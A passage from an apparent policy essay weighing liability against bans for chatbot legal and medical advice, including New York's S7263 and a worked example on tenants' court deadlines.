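Supporters of liability argue that companies should be legally responsible for their chatbots' advice because users cannot check it. Gonzalez points out that a person who impersonated a doctor and made someone ill would face criminal charges, and wants the same standard for chatbots. A company that must pay for bad advice has a reason to prevent it, whereas a warning leaves the risk with the user. This incentive matters most for people who cannot get a second opinion.

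Critics reply that companies will withdraw the advice rather than improve it. Oliver Roberts, a law lecturer and the head of an AI company, argued in Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) that the original S7263 would most hurt people without lawyers and could enrich lawyers. Roberts would forbid only false claims, such as an invented licence or a human review that never took place. Seigel's *AI use in mental health* makes a related point about therapy, where professionals are scarce.

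Whether banning chatbots from giving legal advice helps people depends on what they would do without it. Suppose a chatbot gives 90% of tenants the right court deadline, a lawyer gives 99%, and only 200 of 1,000 tenants can get a lawyer. If the other 800 would find the right deadline 60% of the time unaided, a ban cuts the number of tenants who know it from 900 to 678. Those 800 would have to find it about 88% of the time for the ban to do no harm. People may be better at finding answers without a chatbot than critics of a ban assume. In an experiment by Bean and colleagues, people who used their normal sources named a relevant illness more often than chatbot users did, although the chatbots were older models.

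Liability also differs from a ban because a company could keep answering and insure itself, or make its product ask better questions. Its choice would depend on how courts defined bad advice, and the original S7263 left "substantive" undefined. A company would have less reason to withdraw if it were liable only for stating wrong deadlines than if it were also liable for stating correct ones.

The way victims claim compensation can create another inequality. The original bill would have let victims recover actual damages, and lawyers who work for a share of the award prefer clients with large losses. A surgeon who missed a year's work would lose more income than a cleaner with the same injury, and so would find a lawyer more easily. Enforcement by the attorney general does not depend on a victim's income, but the penalties in the final bill would have gone to the state rather than to victims.
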